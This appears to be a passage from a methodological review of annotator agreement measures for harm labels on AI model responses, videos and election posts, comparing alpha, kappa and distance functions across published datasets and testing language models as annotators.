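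Many medical researchers follow a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which anything from 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". A coefficient of 0.65 is substantial on that scale but too low for even tentative conclusions in content analysis.

For tag sets, the larger problem is that the cut-offs do not carry over from one distance to another. The same annotations by A and B give an alpha of 0.46 with exact-match distance and 0.63 with Dice distance. With 95 safe responses added, alpha is 0.69 with exact-match distance, which is in the tentative range, and 0.81 with Dice distance, which passes the stricter cut-off. The gap is wider for Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper ratings, where alpha is 0.760 when the distance takes account of the order of the four ratings and 0.477 when it treats all disagreements as equal.

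Artstein and Poesio warn that traditional rules of thumb do not apply to coefficients that use weighted distances. In their experiment on what words such as "that" refer to, set distances gave alphas between 0.45 and 0.55. Alpha was 0.998 when they instead compared where the stretches marked by annotators began in the whole dialogue. The stretches were always close to the word, so any two annotators' answers for the same word were close together compared with the length of the dialogue. Measuring positions from the word itself removed this effect, and alpha fell to 0.167 for the beginnings and 0.122 for the ends.

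Menzner and Leidner's lower bound on agreement is another reason to distrust universal cut-offs. If two annotators each tick ten of 1,000 responses but have no ticked responses in common, their agreement is the lowest possible with that many ticks. Their AC1 is still 0.98, which would pass any of these cut-offs.

### Comparing whole distributions of distances

Braylan and colleagues looked for a measure with a more stable meaning across tasks. Alpha compares the average distance between annotations of the same item with the average distance between random annotations, but does not measure how much the two sets of distances overlap. In one of their hypothetical examples, two datasets both have an alpha of 0.33, but the two sets of distances are clearly separate in only one of them.

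Braylan and colleagues propose two measures that use the whole distributions. The first, σ, is the share of distances within items that are small enough that fewer than 5% of random distances would be smaller. It is 0.26 for one of the two hypothetical datasets and 0.98 for the other. The second, KS, is named after the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. They recommend choosing the distance function with the highest KS and then reporting its σ as a lower bound on how much of the agreement goes beyond chance.

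They tested the measures on seven kinds of annotation, including translations and boxes drawn around objects in images. The table shows some of the results. For each task, it lists the distances in order, from the one they expected to be worst to the one they expected to be best.

| Task | Distance | Alpha | KS | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | Levenshtein (counts changed characters) | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
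| | GLEU (compares word sequences) | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | BERTScore (compares meaning with a language model) | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Boxes in images | L2 (compares coordinates) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| | IoU (compares overlapping area) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| | GIoU (refined version of IoU) | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

KS ranks the distances in the expected order for both tasks, while alpha is highest for the crudest distance between boxes. The highest alpha for each of the seven tasks ranged from 0.21 to 0.88, although most of the datasets were reliable. A cut-off of 0.667 would have rejected four of the datasets whichever distance the researchers had chosen.

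Neither measure solves the problem for harm tags. Jaccard and Dice distance always rank pairs of sets in the same order, so KS can't help to choose between them. More seriously, harm annotations have few possible values, and the empty set is often very common. If 90% of the tag sets are empty, at least 81% of random pairs match exactly. Even a perfect match is then too common to count towards σ, which is 0 even for annotators who never disagree. Braylan and colleagues acknowledge that σ underestimates agreement when there are few possible answers, and mention tasks that begin with a yes/no question as a possible case. σ might still be useful for the non-empty sets alone, if the category list is long and no single harm dominates.

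### Setting a minimum for a particular use

It is more practical to follow Passonneau's view that how much agreement is enough depends on how the data will be used. The two annotators who each ticked ten responses, six of them the same, both found self-harm in 1% of the responses. Either annotator's labels would therefore give the team the same estimate of how often the model produces such content. But if the team wants examples for training a filter, four of the ten from either annotator would be responses the other did not tick.

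Alpha is a poor guide even for training. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta (2008) in which machine-learning systems learned well from very unreliable labels as long as the errors were random, but had difficulty with more reliable labels whose errors followed a pattern. An annotator who randomly misses a third of privacy harms may therefore do less damage than one who consistently misses those that involve children.

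For a single rare category, a team can set a minimum alpha based on the intended use, because alpha is close to the share of ticks that a second annotator would match. A team that can accept three unmatched ticks in ten needs an alpha of about 0.7, and should require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 0.7. Alpha for whole tag sets has no such direct meaning, but a team can interpret it by measuring how much its results change when it uses one annotator's tag sets instead of the other's. For example, it can train the filter on each annotator's tag sets and compare which responses are blocked.

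## What studies of harm annotation have measured

Projects that publish harm labels usually report agreement, but often with a simpler measure than alpha for tag sets. They may measure agreement only on whether a text is harmful, or only on one category at a time. In some projects, annotators could give each text only one label, so there were no sets to compare.

### Model responses

In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early large dataset, more than 70 crowdworkers checked pairs of a prompt and a model's response against fourteen harm categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 annotations of 99,734 different pairs, so most pairs have several annotators. Annotators agreed on the safe/unsafe label 81.68% of the time.

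About 55% of the annotations were "unsafe". If 81.68% is the share of annotator pairs who agreed, alpha for the safe/unsafe label is about 0.63. Alpha for whole tag sets could still vary widely. With an average Jaccard distance of 0.85 between two random unsafe tag sets, for example, it would be 0.76 if annotators always named the same harms when both judged a response unsafe, and 0.24 if they agreed on the harms no more than expected by chance.

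Ji and colleagues first had crowdworkers judge the safety of several responses and rank them in a single step. The crowdworkers often disagreed with the researchers, for example about whether an incorrect answer is harmful and how a model should discuss gun control. The researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Because of the disagreement, they split the work into two stages. Crowdworkers first went through the fourteen categories, which determined the safety label, and ranked the responses later. Over two months, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues attribute much of this increase to replacing one broad judgement with a series of yes/no questions.

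These percentages compare the crowdworkers with the research team, not with each other. The crowdworkers also gained experience during those months, and the researchers discussed their questions almost daily. Only about 70 of roughly 200 candidates had passed the entry test, which required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. Some of the later agreement therefore comes from hiring people who already judged harm as the team did.

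*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for Polish texts, most of them model responses. Three annotators independently labeled the first 100 texts, reaching an alpha of 0.92, and then a single annotator labeled each remaining text. Annotators could choose only the most fitting of the taxonomy's fourteen harm categories, a rule the researchers adopted because Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had assigned a single category to 99% of the texts in a preliminary round.

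That is weak evidence that the texts contained only one harm each. A classifier may label only the most obvious harm, and Kou and colleagues found many additional harms when they asked people to look for them. The preliminary labels may also have raised alpha, since the annotators were asked to review and correct them. If there were fifteen equally common labels, and two annotators each accepted 95% of the suggestions and changed the rest at random without reading anything, their alpha would be about 0.90.

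*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covers 60,000 responses from ten models to prompts in twelve South Asian languages. Each response was classified as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The benchmark's harm categories, such as health misinformation, describe the prompts rather than the responses. Eighteen bilingual annotators labeled a sample of 3,000 responses, and their agreement on a jointly labeled subset was 0.67.

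RabakBench, a safety benchmark from Singapore, allows several categories per text. Six trained experts each labeled the same 50 texts using six categories, so each text has an unusually large number of tag sets. However, the texts are forum comments and prompts, not model responses. Chua and colleagues report kappas between 0.68 and 0.72, which measure agreement between three language models and the experts' consensus.

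### Videos and election posts

In *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, 2024), ten trained students labeled 19,422 videos found through keyword searches and lists of suspect channels, and could assign several of six harm categories to each video. Two students watched each of 2,225 videos and agreed 88% of the time on whether the video was harmful.

Jo and colleagues report 88% raw agreement on whether a video was harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 and an AC1 of 0.72. They prefer the percentage because 81% of the videos were harmful, which lowers kappa through the prevalence effect. But prevalence alone can't explain a kappa as low as 0.37. With 81% harmful labels and 88% agreement, kappa would be about 0.61 and AC1 about 0.83. The two published coefficients fit a raw agreement of about 81% rather than 88%, so they may come from a different subset of the labels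 or a different way of averaging over the groups of students.

The students also received further training, after which the researchers measured agreement on each category again.

| Category | Agreement at first | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive (gambling, drugs, gaming) | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| Sexual | 78.0% | 95.4% |
| Clickbait | 77.2% | 81.2% |
| Physical | 71.8% | 89.7% |
| Information | 71.1% | 91.4% |
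| Hate and harassment | 58.8% | 85.2% |

The 58.8% for hate is surprisingly low for a yes/no decision. Two annotators who each ticked a category at random for a fifth of the videos would agree 68% of the time, mostly because both left the box blank. The percentages therefore probably exclude many cases where both annotators left the box blank, in which case the first result for hate is better than it looks.

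*MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025), the paper that released these labels, comes closest to measuring agreement on whole tag sets. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for assigning categories. The researchers must have converted the sets somehow to use kappa, and Jo and colleagues describe measuring the overlap between two annotators' labels. If one shared label counted as a match, 0.76 overstates agreement on the full set, as Marchal and colleagues showed soft-match does.

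In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election from X. Crowdworkers labeled 1,000 of them, with three workers per post. Each worker decided separately whether a post involved conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire.

The mean alpha of 0.62 for the workers in the paper's summary averages only the best set of annotations in each category. Over all sets, alpha was 0.21 for sensationalism, 0.18 for hate speech, 0.15 for speculation and 0.11 for satire. The workers labeled posts in batches of 25, which is far too few for a rare category. With one satirical post in a batch, alpha for satire is 1 if all three workers tick it and 0 if only one does. Picking the best of many batches will give a high alpha even when agreement is generally poor.

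### What the published tag sets could still show

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) describes another dataset, which contains difficult prompts that annotators rated on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The table compares it with the others.

| Study | Material | Labels | People per item | Main agreement figure | Compares full tag sets? |
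|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Prompts with responses | 14 harms, several allowed | About 3 | 81.7% on safe/unsafe | No |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Mostly responses | 14 harms or safe, one allowed | 3 for 100 texts | Alpha 0.92 | No |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Responses | 4, one allowed | Several for a subset | 0.67 | No |
| Chua and colleagues | Forum texts and prompts | 6 harms, several allowed | 6 for 50 texts | Kappa 0.68–0.72, models against people | Only when selecting models |
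| Jo and colleagues | Videos | 6 harms, several allowed | 2 for 2,225 videos | 88% on harmful/harmless | Partly, through overlap |
| Wang and colleagues | Election posts | 5 harms, several allowed | 3 for 1,000 posts | Kappa 0.16–0.43 per category | No |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Prompts | 4-point scale | At least 2 for 225 prompts | Kappa 0.55 on safe/harmful | No |

None of the seven main figures is an alpha computed with Jaccard or MASI distance. Tamme and colleagues report an alpha with MASI distance, but it measures agreement on interview passages, not harms.

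Researchers may be able to use the BeaverTails data to measure this agreement for model responses. The dataset has over three times as many annotated prompt-response pairs as unique ones, which suggests that it keeps each crowdworker's tag set as a separate entry. Calculating alpha requires knowing which tag sets belong to the same response, but not which crowdworker assigned them. A researcher could group the entries by prompt and response, then calculate one coefficient for safe against unsafe and another for the non-empty tag sets.

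A quality-control team reviewed the annotations, which may have removed some disagreements before publication. The 99,734 pairs come from only 16,851 prompts, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts.

The MetaHarm release is less useful for measuring agreement between annotators, because its crowdworker and language-model labels are majority decisions. Wang and colleagues' workers answered true or false for all five categories, so anyone with the individual answers can reconstruct the set of categories each worker chose.

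### Category borders and thresholds

Some disagreement comes from guidelines that list the same content under two categories. The BeaverTails instructions list money laundering as an example of both financial crime and organized crime, and rape as an example of both violence and sexual content. Two crowdworkers labeling a money-laundering scheme can each follow the instructions and choose different categories, which gives a Jaccard distance of 1. The hate speech and discrimination categories also overlap, and their labels had a correlation of 0.41.

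The video taxonomy also has overlapping categories. It lists defamation under both clickbait and hate, and false rumors under information harms, so a made-up scandal about an actor could belong to any of the three. Further training raised agreement on hate by 26 percentage points but agreement on clickbait by only 4. This suggests that the students had mostly needed practice to recognize hate, and that what counted as clickbait remained unclear.

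Annotators can also agree on what a category means but disagree about how serious a case must be to count. Ferrao and colleagues found that when two people rated the same prompt differently, they usually chose neighboring points on the scale. The researchers had selected prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier to label, so their annotators saw few easy cases. When they reduced the scale to safe or harmful, kappa was 0.55, which means the annotators disagreed on roughly 22% of the prompts if both labels were about equally common. A small difference in threshold can therefore change many of the final labels when most cases are borderline.

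The difference in thresholds was larger in the video study. The published rates imply that, among the videos both labeled, the students called about 82% harmful and the language model GPT-4-Turbo about 57%. They disagreed on 34% of the videos, and the difference between their totals accounts for at least 25 of those 34 percentage points.

Inattention also lowers agreement. Wang and colleagues report that before they tightened their entry requirements, some workers answered true to every question or false to every question. Jo and colleagues suspect that low pay and a lack of training contributed to the poor results of their 544 crowdworkers, whose alpha was 0.21. Three workers labeled each video, and for 39% of the videos that a majority called harmful, no two workers agreed on any category.

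### Differences between groups of people

Annotators' backgrounds can affect what they regard as harmful. Wang and colleagues asked their 34 annotators about their politics and tested whether the answers were associated with the labels they chose. They measured each association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Ideology had a V of 0.27 with speculation, 0.17 with hate speech and 0.06 with conspiracy. Annotators further to the right chose hate speech somewhat more often and speculation slightly less often.

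This study's definition of hate speech may have increased the effect of politics on the labels. The definition includes false statements that damage someone's reputation, so workers who disagree about whether an accusation against a politician is true will also disagree about whether the post is hate speech.

The very small p-values make these results look more certain than they are. The tests treat about 3,000 annotations as independent, but they come from 34 people, including three Republicans and one very conservative person, so one worker's habits can look like a difference between groups. Each worker also read only about 88 of the 1,000 posts, so the groups partly judged different posts. A better study would recruit many people from each group and have all of them read the same posts.

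*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) cites earlier research in which judgements of toxicity varied with annotators' racial identity. Screening annotators can hide such variation. A project that hires only people who agree with its researchers on a test will measure less disagreement, but its labels will be weaker evidence of how other groups would judge the same responses.

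### Error or legitimate difference

A low coefficient can't show whether annotators made mistakes or had different but reasonable standards. Suppose four people check 100 responses for violence. All four tick the same 20 responses, exactly two tick each of another 20, and nobody ticks the other 60. Alpha is 0.68 whether the split on those 20 responses came from mistakes or from different standards.

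Alpha depends on how many people tick each response, not on who they are, so it is the same in two different versions of this project. In one, the same two people always tick the 20 disputed responses because they regard verbal threats as violence and their colleagues don't. In the other, the two people vary from response to response because everyone overlooks a threat now and then.

Calculating alpha for each pair of annotators shows the difference. In the first version, alpha is 1 for the two people who count threats and for the two who don't. In the second, it is about 0.68 for every pair if the lapses are spread evenly. A team can do the same for groups of annotators if it has recorded who made each annotation and has enough people in each group.

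Even a consistent split doesn't prove that both views are legitimate, because the two people who ignore threats may have misread the guidelines. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between projects that need everyone to apply one definition and projects that try to capture different perspectives. The split is an error to correct in the first kind of project, but in the second it is a result worth keeping, and a majority vote would erase it.

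If a project needs one definition, Cheng and colleagues recommend that annotators label a sample, discuss their disagreements, and relabel it until they reach a target level of agreement. They then repeat the process with new samples until they reach the target on the first attempt. New samples are necessary because annotators who have just discussed a case will probably agree on it, even if they would disagree on the next one.

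### Testing language models as annotators

Labeling with language models is much cheaper than labeling with people. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, labeling 1,000 posts cost between $0.05 and $8.97 with a model and an estimated $130 with one crowdworker. Before relying on a model, a team needs to know how well its labels match those of people.

Chua and colleagues used the Alt-Test, which leaves out one expert at a time. For each text, it measures how similar the model's tags and the left-out expert's tags are to those of the other five experts. The model wins if its tags are at least as similar as the left-out expert's. The win rate, averaged over all six experts, estimates how often the model does as well as a randomly chosen expert.

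When annotators assign sets of tags, the choice of similarity measure can determine whether a model or an expert agrees better with the panel. Suppose the model and one of six experts are each compared with the other five, who all tick violence and crime. The model ticks only violence, and the expert ticks violence, crime and privacy. Each differs from the panel on one category, so Hamming similarity gives a tie, which counts as a win for the model. Jaccard similarity is 1/2 for the model and 2/3 for the expert, so the model loses. Jaccard similarity always drops more for a missing tag than for an extra one, which suits a team that worries about overlooked harms.

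Chua and colleagues compared six models with experts using accuracy, Hamming similarity and two versions of Jaccard similarity, then chose the three that matched the experts best. They used only 50 texts, so if a model wins against one expert on 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), He, Leng and colleagues ask whether a model can replace a person without changing the group's alpha. They calculate alpha for the human group, replace one person at a time with the model, and calculate it again. They repeat this on many resampled sets of items and test whether the difference stays within a margin chosen in advance. The model passed this test on a dataset of film ratings but not on one of political fact-checks. Both datasets have one value per item, but the method would also work for items with several categories if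 alpha used Jaccard distance.

A model can easily pass this test if the human annotators hardly agree. If three people tick boxes at random, alpha is about 0, and it stays there when a model that also ticks at random replaces one of them. A model that matches the group's views better than its members match each other raises alpha and may fail. The test measures whether a model agrees with the annotators about as much as they agree with each other, so it is useful only if the human group is already reliable.

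A model's agreement with human labels is easier to interpret alongside people's agreement with each other on the same material. GPT-4o, the judge in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's study, had a kappa of 0.64 with human labels, close to the 0.67 between people. In a smaller check by Ferrao and colleagues, a model judged whether descriptions of a user's intent were accurate. Its kappa with an expert was 0.48, compared with 0.60 between a second person and the expert.

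Raw agreement can mislead here too. In the video study, GPT-4-Turbo and the crowdworkers' majority each matched the trained students on 66% of harmful/harmless decisions. But the crowdworkers called most videos harmful and recognized only 29% of the harmless ones. Kappa with the students, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.25 for the model and 0.04 for the crowdworkers, barely above chance.

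The model also did better on the categories, assigning exactly the same set of tags as the students to 39% of the videos they had found harmful, compared with 14% for the crowdworkers. The tags it assigned were usually right, but it missed more than half of those the students had assigned. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and current models would probably do better.

### Agreement between models and between runs

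Some projects run one model several times and report agreement between the runs. Three runs of GPT-4-Turbo on the videos had an alpha of 0.78, far above the crowdworkers' 0.21. Yet the majority vote of such runs matched the students' exact tag set for only 39% of the harmful videos. Agreement between runs mainly measures how random a model's output is, so a model that repeated the same wrong answers in every run would score 1.

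Agreement between different models is somewhat stronger evidence than agreement between repeated runs of one model, but different models also have a lot in common, including much of their training text. In Tamme and colleagues' interview study, average MASI alphas for repeated runs of one model, using a list of codes that the model had written, ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. Agreement between eight models that used a shared list was about 0.69. The lists differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap shows why a project should not treat three runs as three annotators.

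Cheng and colleagues show mathematically how shared errors inflate agreement. Let T be the share of items a model labels correctly and R the share on which it matches human labels. If people err at a rate e, and all wrong labels are equally likely, then for a yes/no question

R = (1 − 2e) × T + e + J.

J measures how much more often the model and the people choose the same label than their separate error rates would predict. Suppose the people and the model are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items and J is 0. If they make the same errors, they agree on every item and J is 0.18. A model that is right only 85% of the time would agree with the people on 95% of items if it repeated all their errors and added some of its own.

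The same reasoning applies when the second annotator is another model. Keeping only the labels three models agree on, as *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* did in its first phase, will remove many random mistakes but not the ones all three models make.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much more models can agree with each other than with people. The table gives Cohen's kappa for four of the study's categories. The first two columns are averages over pairs. The last column is the kappa between the majority vote of three models and that of three people, averaged over different combinations of models.

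| Category | Between people | Between models | Majority of models against majority of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

In all four categories, the models agree with each other more than their majority vote agrees with the workers'. The models may share a way of labeling satire that differs from the workers', or the workers' labels may be too inconsistent for any annotator to match. The data can't separate these explanations, because the only reference is the workers' majority vote.

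Wang and colleagues emphasize recall, the share of the workers' positive labels that the models also found, which was 0.85 for speculation. But the individual models marked between 33% and 59% of all posts as speculation, and an annotator who applies a label that often will find most of the positive cases. The kappa of 0.31 also accounts for the posts that the models marked as speculation and the workers did not.

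Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Wang and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models agreed slightly less with the workers than a majority vote of three. Cheng and colleagues tested extra models on items where the best model was unsure, and in at least one task the extra votes brought no improvement. Extra models help only if their mistakes differ from the first model's. A project can check this by having experts label a sample of the responses on which all the models agree.
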